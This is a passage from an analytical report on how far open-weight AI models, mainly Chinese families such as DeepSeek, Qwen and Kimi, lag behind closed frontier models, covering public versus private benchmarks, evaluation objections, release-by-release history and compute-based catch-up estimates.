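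In Ihle's data, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. yaroslavvb's chart has nearly the opposite shape because of its doubtful ten-month lag for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Ihle's early data have a weakness too, since some of the 2023 and 2024 scores come from the developers themselves. Still, Ihle's small lag at the start of 2025 is more believable than yaroslavvb's long one, because it agrees with the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1. How much the lag has grown since is less certain.

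### Why public and private tests disagree

The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train towards public tests. A team can run each trial version of its model on a well-known benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score, without putting any test questions in the training data. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) described a more expensive method, in which laboratories train models in simulated environments where the model attempts a task and software checks the outcome. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and Chinese laboratories buy them later for much less. Lambert expects Chinese laboratories to keep up on any test that such an environment can imitate.

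This makes the lag look shorter than it is on public tests, and affects private tests less. V4 Pro's software scores fit the explanation well. It was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench, though the two tests also contain different tasks. Newly added tests may have a similar effect to private ones. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had just added to its index, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. Lambert thinks that Chinese developers concentrate only slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, and calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting. Open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but he finds them unexpectedly strong on many obscure tests.

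Leaked test data could also inflate public scores. Benchmark questions and answers spread across the web, and a developer who doesn't filter them out trains on them by accident. To measure the effect, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each public task a private counterpart of the same kind and difficulty, and calculating for each model m:

inflation gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control)

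One experiment of this type tested 20 models and found that they scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public tests than on the matched tasks. The experiment did not include large coding projects.

Leaks shorten the measured lag only if they help open-weight models more than closed ones, and the evidence doesn't support that. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half than on the private half, Anthropic's 4.8 points and open-weight models 3.8 points. Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse on the public half. On this benchmark, moving to private tasks would make open-weight models look better relative to OpenAI's. The groups were small, and *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason for further checks rather than proof of memorisation. The benchmark is still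 relevant to V4 Pro because DeepSeek reported the model's score on the public half.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, provides similar evidence. Its private and public halves ranked 47 model configurations almost identically (a correlation of about 0.97), and no model had an unusually large advantage on the public half. But GIM was new in May 2026, so developers had had little time to train on it. It is good evidence that keeping tasks private doesn't by itself change how models rank, but weaker evidence about tests that developers have been working towards for years.

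These comparisons use two halves of one benchmark, but the private tests in Ihle's analysis and in CAISI's suite are separate tests that differ from the public ones in subject and difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly criticizes a comparison between public and private coding tasks for not establishing that the tasks were equally hard. Ihle grouped the benchmarks by subject and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data can't separate the effect of subject from that of secrecy. If private tests are mostly about subjects in which open-weight models are weak, they give a longer lag than a balanced set would.

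If open-weight models are trained on narrower data, they would really be weaker outside familiar tasks. Ihle suggests that the big closed laboratories have more varied data, more business customers and more feedback from real use. Private tests would then reveal a weakness that public tests miss, and the lag on everyday work could be even longer, because private tests also resemble the tasks on which developers train. Ihle calls this speculation. Lambert expects something similar in accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is less public than it is for code, but he says there is very little evidence on these subjects.

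Some of the evidence goes against them. Vals AI, a testing company, runs private benchmarks written by experts in finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding. *Open vs closed model gap revisited*, a blog post by the company Gradient, reports that Kimi K3 came third on Vals AI's combined index, behind only Claude Fable 5, at 75.1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5, at 74.8. At least for that model, performance did not generally collapse on private professional tests.

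Poor hosting makes the measured lag longer than the real one, especially on private tests. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to the model's developer, so they often use an open-weight model hosted by another company that promises not to keep the data. Ihle, METR and Epoch AI all do this. The hosting company may run the model with small errors that lower its scores and are hard to detect from outside. On several public tests, the developers report the scores themselves, and they presumably run their own models correctly.

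CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro by running the weights on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA score. Small choices in the setup can change results. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Evaluators can run the weights themselves only once the developer releases them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written before the model's open release, covered only a selection of hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

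Closed laboratories may also have seen some of the private tests, which would again make the measured lag too long. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems. Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to a server outside their control, so ARC-AGI's semi-private tasks have passed through closed developers' services. If that exposure raised the closed models' scores, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag is measured from too early a date. Nobody knows how large this effect is.

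Training towards public tests is the best-supported reason to distrust the short lags, while hosting and exposure are the main reasons to distrust the longest lags on private tests. CAISI controlled the hosting for its July result on GLM-5.2 and found the model about level with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months, compared with yaroslavvb's 3.4 months for the same model. Adding two or three months to estimates from public tests seems reasonable, but doubling them seems too much.

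### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the government has a stake in how Chinese models score. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that ["American AI dominates"](S9) and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

 

That is a reason to check the numbers, but several of CAISI's findings were unfavourable to American developers. In September 2025, it reported that an American model did the same work as V3.1 for 35 per cent less, but by May 2026 it had found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. It also named V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Ihle, who used none of CAISI's results, found at least as long a lag on private benchmarks as CAISI did.

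A second complaint is that CAISI's choice of tests produced the long lag. CAISI replies that it fixed the suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks according to the results. That rules out dropping the tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the original selection still affects the measured lag. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 would carry as much weight as all three mathematics tests together. The suite has since changed, and ARC-AGI-2 is missing from the results for GLM-5.2. Its absence could explain part of the apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six.

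The gap is much smaller on another test, LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind in October 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Yet only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and a small difference in points on one test doesn't convert directly into a lag in months.

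Combining the domains into one number causes another problem, because the formula assumes that a single capability explains a model's results on every task. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it badly in hacking. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on measurement, *Models*, lists the presence of several abilities as one caveat to this kind of statistical model. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns more generally that AI benchmark data often differ from the data statisticians designed the method for. For a model as uneven as V4 Pro, the overall score depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the evaluators include and how they weight them.

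Outsiders also can't check whether PortBench's tasks are fair, whether its hidden test cases contain errors, or whether its programs resemble ones that American developers happen to train on. In May 2026, CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark, but the July report on GLM-5.2 contained only a short summary. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes this as a trade-off: open benchmarks are easy to check and reproduce but become targets for developers, while closed benchmarks protect the tasks but are less transparent. CAISI could answer much of the criticism by publishing PortBench's tasks once it has replaced them with new ones.

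## Llama, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Kimi: the record since 2023

Meta's Llama was the best-known open-weight family until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Since then, most of the strongest open-weight models have come from the Chinese families DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi.

The table uses ECI scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 data to match each leading open-weight model with the first closed model that scored at least as high, and gives the months between their releases. The scores are best guesses, and the table leaves out slower, more expensive versions such as GPT-5.4 Pro. The last column is Raschka's count on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, converted to months. A dash marks a missing value.

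| Open-weight model | Release date | ECI | Points behind best closed model that day | First closed model at that level | Months behind (ECI) | Months behind (Progress Index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 18 Jul 2023 | 113.1 | 12.8 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3-70B | 18 Apr 2024 | 122.7 | 5.0 | GPT-4 | 13.2 | – |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 Jun 2024 | 125.7 | 3.2 | GPT-4 | 14.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 129.1 | 1.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 2.3 |
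| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.4 | 7.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 133.1 | 9.7 | o1-preview | 3.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.9 | 3.0 | o1 | 1.1 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 Apr 2025 | 133.1 | 11.9 | o1-preview | 6.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, revised | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 5.1 | o1 | 5.3 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 12 Jul 2025 | 140.6 | 6.8 | o1 | 6.8 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 145.8 | 1.6 | o3 | 3.3 | – |
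| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 145.6 | 4.4 | o3 | 6.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 7.0 | o3 | 7.5 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 5.5 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 149.9 | 6.7 | GPT-5 | 8.0 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.6 | 5.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | – | – | – | – | 3.1 |
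| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 Nov 2026 | – | – | – | – | 2.1 |

Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking matter to the history of their model families, although none was the best open-weight model by ECI when it came out.

### Llama

Llama 2 was far behind GPT-4. Epoch AI measured it at 25 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the score expected from guessing, since each question has four answer choices. GPT-4's June 2023 version got 33 per cent, so neither model did well. The table has no closed model matched to Llama 2 because Epoch AI has no score for the first versions of GPT-3.5. A January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored one percentage point higher than Llama 2.

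Open developers came close to GPT-4 in the spring of 2024. Llama 3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came out 13 and 15 months after GPT-4. Those gaps fit well with a 2024 Epoch AI report that estimated the lag at about a year, with results from 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark.

Then, in less than seven weeks, Llama 3.1-405B cut the lag from 15 months to about one month, though it scored only 3.3 points more than Qwen2-72B. The lag fell so far because closed models had hardly improved. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scores less than three points higher, so a small gain was enough to put Llama ahead of more than a year of closed releases. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1-405B got 51 per cent and GPT-4o 49, a difference well within the error of about three points on each score.

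The 1.1-month figure depends on Llama 3.1-405B's lead of only 0.14 points over GPT-4o on the ECI. If Llama were level or slightly behind, GPT-4o would be the model to match and the lag would be 2.3 months, the same as Raschka's count.

Llama 4 was a disappointment by the same measure. Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, has the same ECI score as DeepSeek-V3, which was then more than three months old. DeepSeek's update to V3, published twelve days before Maverick, scored four points higher than Maverick, and R1 scored almost seven points higher. Maverick trailed the best closed model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 11.9 points, whereas Llama 3.1-405B had been within one point of the frontier about eight months earlier.

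Part of the shortfall comes from comparing Maverick with models that reason at length before answering, which it does not do. But it also trailed models that don't, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, from February and April 2025, which both score between 137 and 138. Meta also used much less computation to train Maverick than Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI estimates 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth as many.

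Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was much stronger, but Meta kept its weights private. It was released on 8 April 2026 and scores 155.1. The first closed models to score higher had come out 62 days earlier, so if Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model that day would have been two months behind. Instead, the best was GLM-5.1, which had been released the day before and was eight months behind.

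### DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1-405B and scored four points higher, with less than a tenth of the training computation by Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI had added the full version of o1 to ChatGPT three weeks before DeepSeek-V3's release and opened it to outside developers nine days before, and no open-weight model could yet reason nearly as well. Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's tests, was 20 percentage points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond and 29 behind on MATH Level 5, a set of competition math problems.

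R1 closed most of that distance 25 days after V3. DeepSeek built it by training V3 further, and it scored 139.9 on the ECI, 6.7 points above V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1, including V3's training, took only about 6 per cent more computation than V3 alone. R1 reproduced o1's main distinguishing feature, a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and DeepSeek's chatbot let users read it. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a newsletter guide from December 2025, no consumer chatbot had shown the whole chain before. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20 per cent a few days later.

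R1 came closer to o1 on some measures than on others. On the ECI, it is 3.9 points above o1-preview and 3.0 below the full o1, but on the SemiAnalysis composite it was behind even o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is an exaggeration, since Understanding AI reports that Chinese companies rushed to put R1 into their products. The claim is more plausible for long tasks with software tools, where they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the work that businesses pay Anthropic for.

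In the table, Llama 3.1-405B came closer to the frontier than R1 in both days and points, although many accounts treat R1 as the closest that open-weight models have come. Llama was 33 days behind when it came out. R1 was 34 days behind, counting from o1's release to outside developers, or 46 counting from its release in ChatGPT. R1 is still the more impressive result, because it caught up with a frontier that had jumped by 12.8 points in six months, while the frontier Llama caught up with had barely moved in over a year.

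DeepSeek later fell further behind. V3.2, released in December 2025, was 7.5 months behind the frontier on the ECI, even though its V3.2 Speciale variant beat every other model, open or closed, on MathArena's final-answer competitions. CAISI estimated that the next model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

### Qwen

Alibaba has published good models in more sizes than its rivals. Understanding AI found a very good Qwen model at nearly every size up to 235 billion parameters. On the Artificial Analysis index of the time, the 235-billion-parameter version scored 57, the 32-billion version scored 52, and the 4-billion version, which is small enough for a laptop, scored 43. According to the ATOM Project, Qwen had become the most downloaded model family in the world by the end of 2025. DeepSeek also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's outputs and published it.

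Whether Qwen leads among mid-sized models depends on the index. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, four points above a Qwen model twice its size. On the ECI, the Qwen model is five points ahead. gpt-oss-120b is strong at reasoning but weak at recalling facts, and answered only 16.8 per cent of questions correctly on the factual test SimpleQA, so how the two models rank depends heavily on which tests an index includes.

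Qwen3-235B Thinking brought open-weight models to within 1.6 points of the frontier in July 2025, the closest they had come since Llama 3.1-405B. The gap widened again 13 days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

Alibaba kept several of its largest models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.7 Max. Judging by their ECI scores, this made little difference to the lag. Qwen2.5-Max came out a week after R1 and scored six points less. Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI estimates used three times the training computation of Qwen3-235B, scored slightly below it, though with a very wide error range. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus, at 149.1 on 31 March 2026, would clearly have taken the open-weight lead if its weights had been released, and GLM-5.1 passed that score a week later. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed made a much larger difference.

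### Kimi

Moonshot's first trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, was behind DeepSeek's revised R1 when it came out in July 2025. K2 Thinking, the reasoning version released in November, scored five points higher. Understanding AI called it arguably the best open model, and it led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index with 67 points. Epoch AI's later data puts it about level with Qwen3-235B Thinking, a fifth of a point behind. K2 Thinking could also make several hundred tool calls in a row, which long tasks require and few open-weight models could then do. Moonshot took the open-weight lead on the ECI with K2.5 in January 2026, lost it to GLM-5.1 in April, and regained it with K2.6 within two weeks.

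Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. It came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ranked third on Vals AI's combined index. But on Arena, a site where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, it ranked only 22nd in the last week of November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology news site.

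K3's low rank on Arena makes its lag look larger than it is, because the 21 models above it are all within 39 points. Arena turns votes into ratings on the Elo scale, where K3 had 1488 points and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527. With that difference, the leader would win about 56 per cent of votes between the two. Fable 5, K3's closed rival in July, had 1504 points and would win about 52 per cent of votes against K3, so the two are nearly level on Arena, as they were on the Intelligence Index.

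Arena's general leaderboard separates strong models poorly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was one point above Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released nine months later and which led the Intelligence Index. People voting on everyday questions may not notice differences that matter in long or difficult work. The web development leaderboard separates models better. K3 was 164 points behind Fable 5.2 there, so Fable 5.2 would win about 72 per cent of votes between the two.

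The same weakness shows up when K3 is compared with its successor. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built by training K3 further, scored 55 on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), while K3 scored 44. On Arena's general board, K3.1 Pro had 1483 points, five fewer than K3, a difference within the margin of error. The improvement did show up on Agent Arena, a separate board based on evidence from real working sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Over 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was 5.1 per cent better than the average model and K3 was 0.9 per cent better, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

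### Does a new type of task restart the lag?

In one common account of this history, closed labs build models that can do a new type of task, open-weight developers do the same some months later, and by then the closed labs have moved on to another type. The usual example is reasoning, where DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and the next type is long tasks that use software tools.

The gap between open and closed models' ECI scores has repeatedly narrowed and widened. It was 1.0 point when Llama 3.1-405B came out and 11.7 points after the release of the full o1. R1 cut it to 3.0, and OpenAI's o3 widened it to 7.4. Qwen3-235B Thinking brought it down to 1.6, but it was back to 7.6 when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. K2.5 narrowed it to between 5 and 6 points, after which it rose to 8.4 before K2.6 brought it back to between 5 and 6.

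This saw-tooth shape is weak evidence for the account, because any two groups that take turns setting records would produce it. The account also implies that the gap should widen most when closed models learn something new. That happened once, with o1, and the gap grew by more than 10 points. Later increases were smaller and followed stronger versions of reasoning models, so a new type of task isn't needed to explain them.

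The lag has also not returned to near zero each time. Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the end of Epoch AI's data in May 2026, the gap never fell below four ECI points. Closed models have improved faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a five-point gap equals about four months. The frontier's steady climb seems to explain the record since mid-2025 better than a lag that repeatedly closes and reopens.

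Arena ratings give a different impression. In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, Tunguz (2026) counted four times that an open-weight model drew level with the closed leaders: R1, GLM-4.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. None of them got clearly ahead. Arena's general board separates strong models only a little, so drawing level there is a low bar. Tunguz is also a venture investor who writes about the business prospects of these models.

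Results on individual benchmarks support the account better. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent, the highest among the models Artificial Analysis (2026) measured. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research in the same kind of environment, it scored 34 per cent, against 63 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most open-weight models scored under 10 per cent. Open developers therefore led on the established test but were far behind on the newer one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because people who build indexes drop tests that no longer separate the leading models and add ones that do.

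Humanity's Last Exam offers a cleaner comparison because it has an official refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 of its questions. Moonshot's own results table, which IT之家 reprinted, includes scores on both versions.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Diamond | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 51.1 | 39.4 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 42.6 | 21.6 | −21.0 |
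| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 57.6 | 55.1 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 59.8 | 60.9 | +1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 53.6 | 65.8 | +12.2 |

K3.1 Pro trailed GPT-6 Astra by 2.5 points on the original exam and by 26.4 on the refined version, which covers the same subject. Open developers may have trained towards the original exam, including its faulty questions. Or the refined version may have fewer of the easy questions that gave weaker models most of their points. Either way, part of the apparent catch-up on the original exam came from the exam itself.

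### The leading open-weight model at the end of 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026. Moonshot began offering it through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported.

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model has repeatedly scored three points below the best closed one. In February 2026, GLM-5 scored 50 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In April, K2.6 scored 54 and three closed models tied at 57, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. K3 was three points behind in July, and so was K3.1 Pro in October, when it scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The main exception was GLM-5.2, which was nine points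 behind in June. The repeated three-point gap is partly a coincidence, because the tests in the index changed several times over these months.

It ended on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60 per cent of the index.

| Model | Weights | Score on version 5, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 |
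| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published on 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 32 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model changed. Test secrecy is only part of the reason. The gaps were widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Moonshot had also found itself far behind when it ran those two tests. On the private coding test FrontierCode 2.0, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Opus 5.5.

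Closed models then moved further ahead. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The gap was then 18 points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a gap of 11 to 12 points on 4 December, but that figure matches the October scores and was probably out of date. Its headline also reported that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a closed model's level, but 93 days was K3.1 Pro's lag a month after its release.

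Raschka's short lag is compatible with an 18-point gap, because Raschka matched K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.1, while the 18-point gap is between K3.1 Pro and the newer Fable 5.2.

Other open-weight developers are well behind Moonshot on this index. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, but K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in Raschka's ranking a month later. Until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the best open-weight model was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model.

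## How followers catch up

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5. A laboratory with much less hardware can follow this closely for three reasons. The computation needed to reach a given capability falls every year. Once a leading laboratory has shown that a method works, rivals can reproduce it. A follower can also train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation.

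### What leaders and followers spend on training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Closed developers rarely publish this number, so Epoch AI estimates it and labels each estimate confident, likely or speculative.

| Model | Weights | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 14 Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
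| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 24 Feb 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, revised | Open | 28 May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 9 Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open | 25 Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5 Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
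| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 6 Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 1 Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 27 Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

All the open-weight models in the table took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. In the eight months between the revised R1 and K2.5, open developers gained six ECI points with only 45 per cent more compute, so most of that progress came from using compute more efficiently. Closed models vary far more in training compute. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower, though both compute estimates are speculative.

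### From a gap in compute to a lag in months

Suppose a leader uses C operations to reach some level of capability, and the compute needed for the same result then falls by a factor of a each year. After t years, the result takes C / aᵗ operations. A follower who can afford only C / r gets there when aᵗ equals r, which gives

lag in years = ln r / ln a

For GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, r is about 11.4. The required compute has to halve about three and a half times to fall by that factor, so the lag is about three and a half halving times. A follower that doubles its budget shortens the lag by one halving time.

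Researchers disagree widely about a. The lowest common estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues took a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, and added terms that let the same size and data count for more each year. Their data cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also got about 3, from the falling prices of open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes both figures.

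*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, puts the rate much higher. For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the author listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement was about 60-fold. Allowing for other research, the author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

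Ho and colleagues tried to isolate better methods of pre-training, whereas MIRI counted anything that lets a later model match an earlier one, including post-training (further training after pre-training) and the use of other models' outputs. MIRI's definition is the relevant one for the lag, but its numbers are less certain, because the yearly fall ranged from about 2-fold at one score level to 30,000-fold at another. Some steps also have little to do with better methods. For example, Grok 3 set the starting point for one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with far less compute.

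A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models with unusually heavy training. The author removed both, which left the median at 16× and lowered the average to 44×, and the commenter withdrew the point. The commenter still thought that training towards benchmarks inflated the later models' scores. For one score level, the commenter expected the least compute needed to reach it to fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author expected a 20-fold fall.

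Researchers at Epoch AI had made nearly the same calculation earlier in 2025 and got a median of about 10, but they considered it unreliable and put it in an appendix. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, software progress is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, though relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A rate of 10 to 20 seems the best estimate for catching up, since two people who disagreed about the method both forecast rates in or near that range.

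| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Time to halve | Lag when r is 11.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 | 7.6 months | 26.6 months |
| Epoch AI's 2025 appendix, median | 10 | 3.6 months | 12.7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 3.0 months | 10.5 months |
| MIRI, overall view | 20 | 2.8 months | 9.7 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2.0 months | 7.1 months |

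Most measured lags are shorter than these. Solving the formula for a, the eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro requires a value of about 38. A six-month lag requires about 130, and Epoch AI's four months requires about 1,500. The first value is within MIRI's range and the second is near the top of its interval, but nobody has proposed a rate close to 1,500. Either something besides a steady fall in cost explains the shortest lags, or the formula is incomplete.

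### Where the formula goes wrong

The most obvious possible cause of the mismatch is an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute. If OpenAI used a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates, r is 3.8 and an eight-month lag implies an a of only 7. If it used three times the estimate, the same lag implies an a of about 200. But the mismatch also appears with better-documented models. The revised R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of its compute, which implies an impossible a of about 4,000.

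Dates matter nearly as much. The formula measures the lag from when the leader trained its model, but published lags start from the release. If OpenAI held GPT-5 for three months longer after training than Moonshot held K2.5, an eight-month lag would actually be eleven months, and the value of a needed to explain it would drop from 38 to 14. For a four-month lag, it would drop from 1,500 to 65. The true difference is unknown, but three months is plausible given that OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven.

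Followers' compute budgets also grow while they catch up. If a follower's compute grows by a factor of b each year, the lag becomes ln r / ln(ab). Between the revised R1 and K2.5, open developers' compute grew about 1.7-fold a year, which cuts the lag from 10.5 months to 8.8 when a is 16. If their compute tripled each year, the lag would be 7.5 months. Kimi K3 may be a sign of faster growth, since it has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

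The formula also leaves out the compute that developers and users need after pre-training. MIRI's author thinks post-training adds less than 10 per cent for most models, but Grok 4 is an exception. Reasoning models use more compute on every answer, so a developer can reach a given score with less training by letting the model think for longer. Some of the apparent fall in training compute is therefore offset by the extra compute needed from whoever runs the model.

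### Copying a method that works

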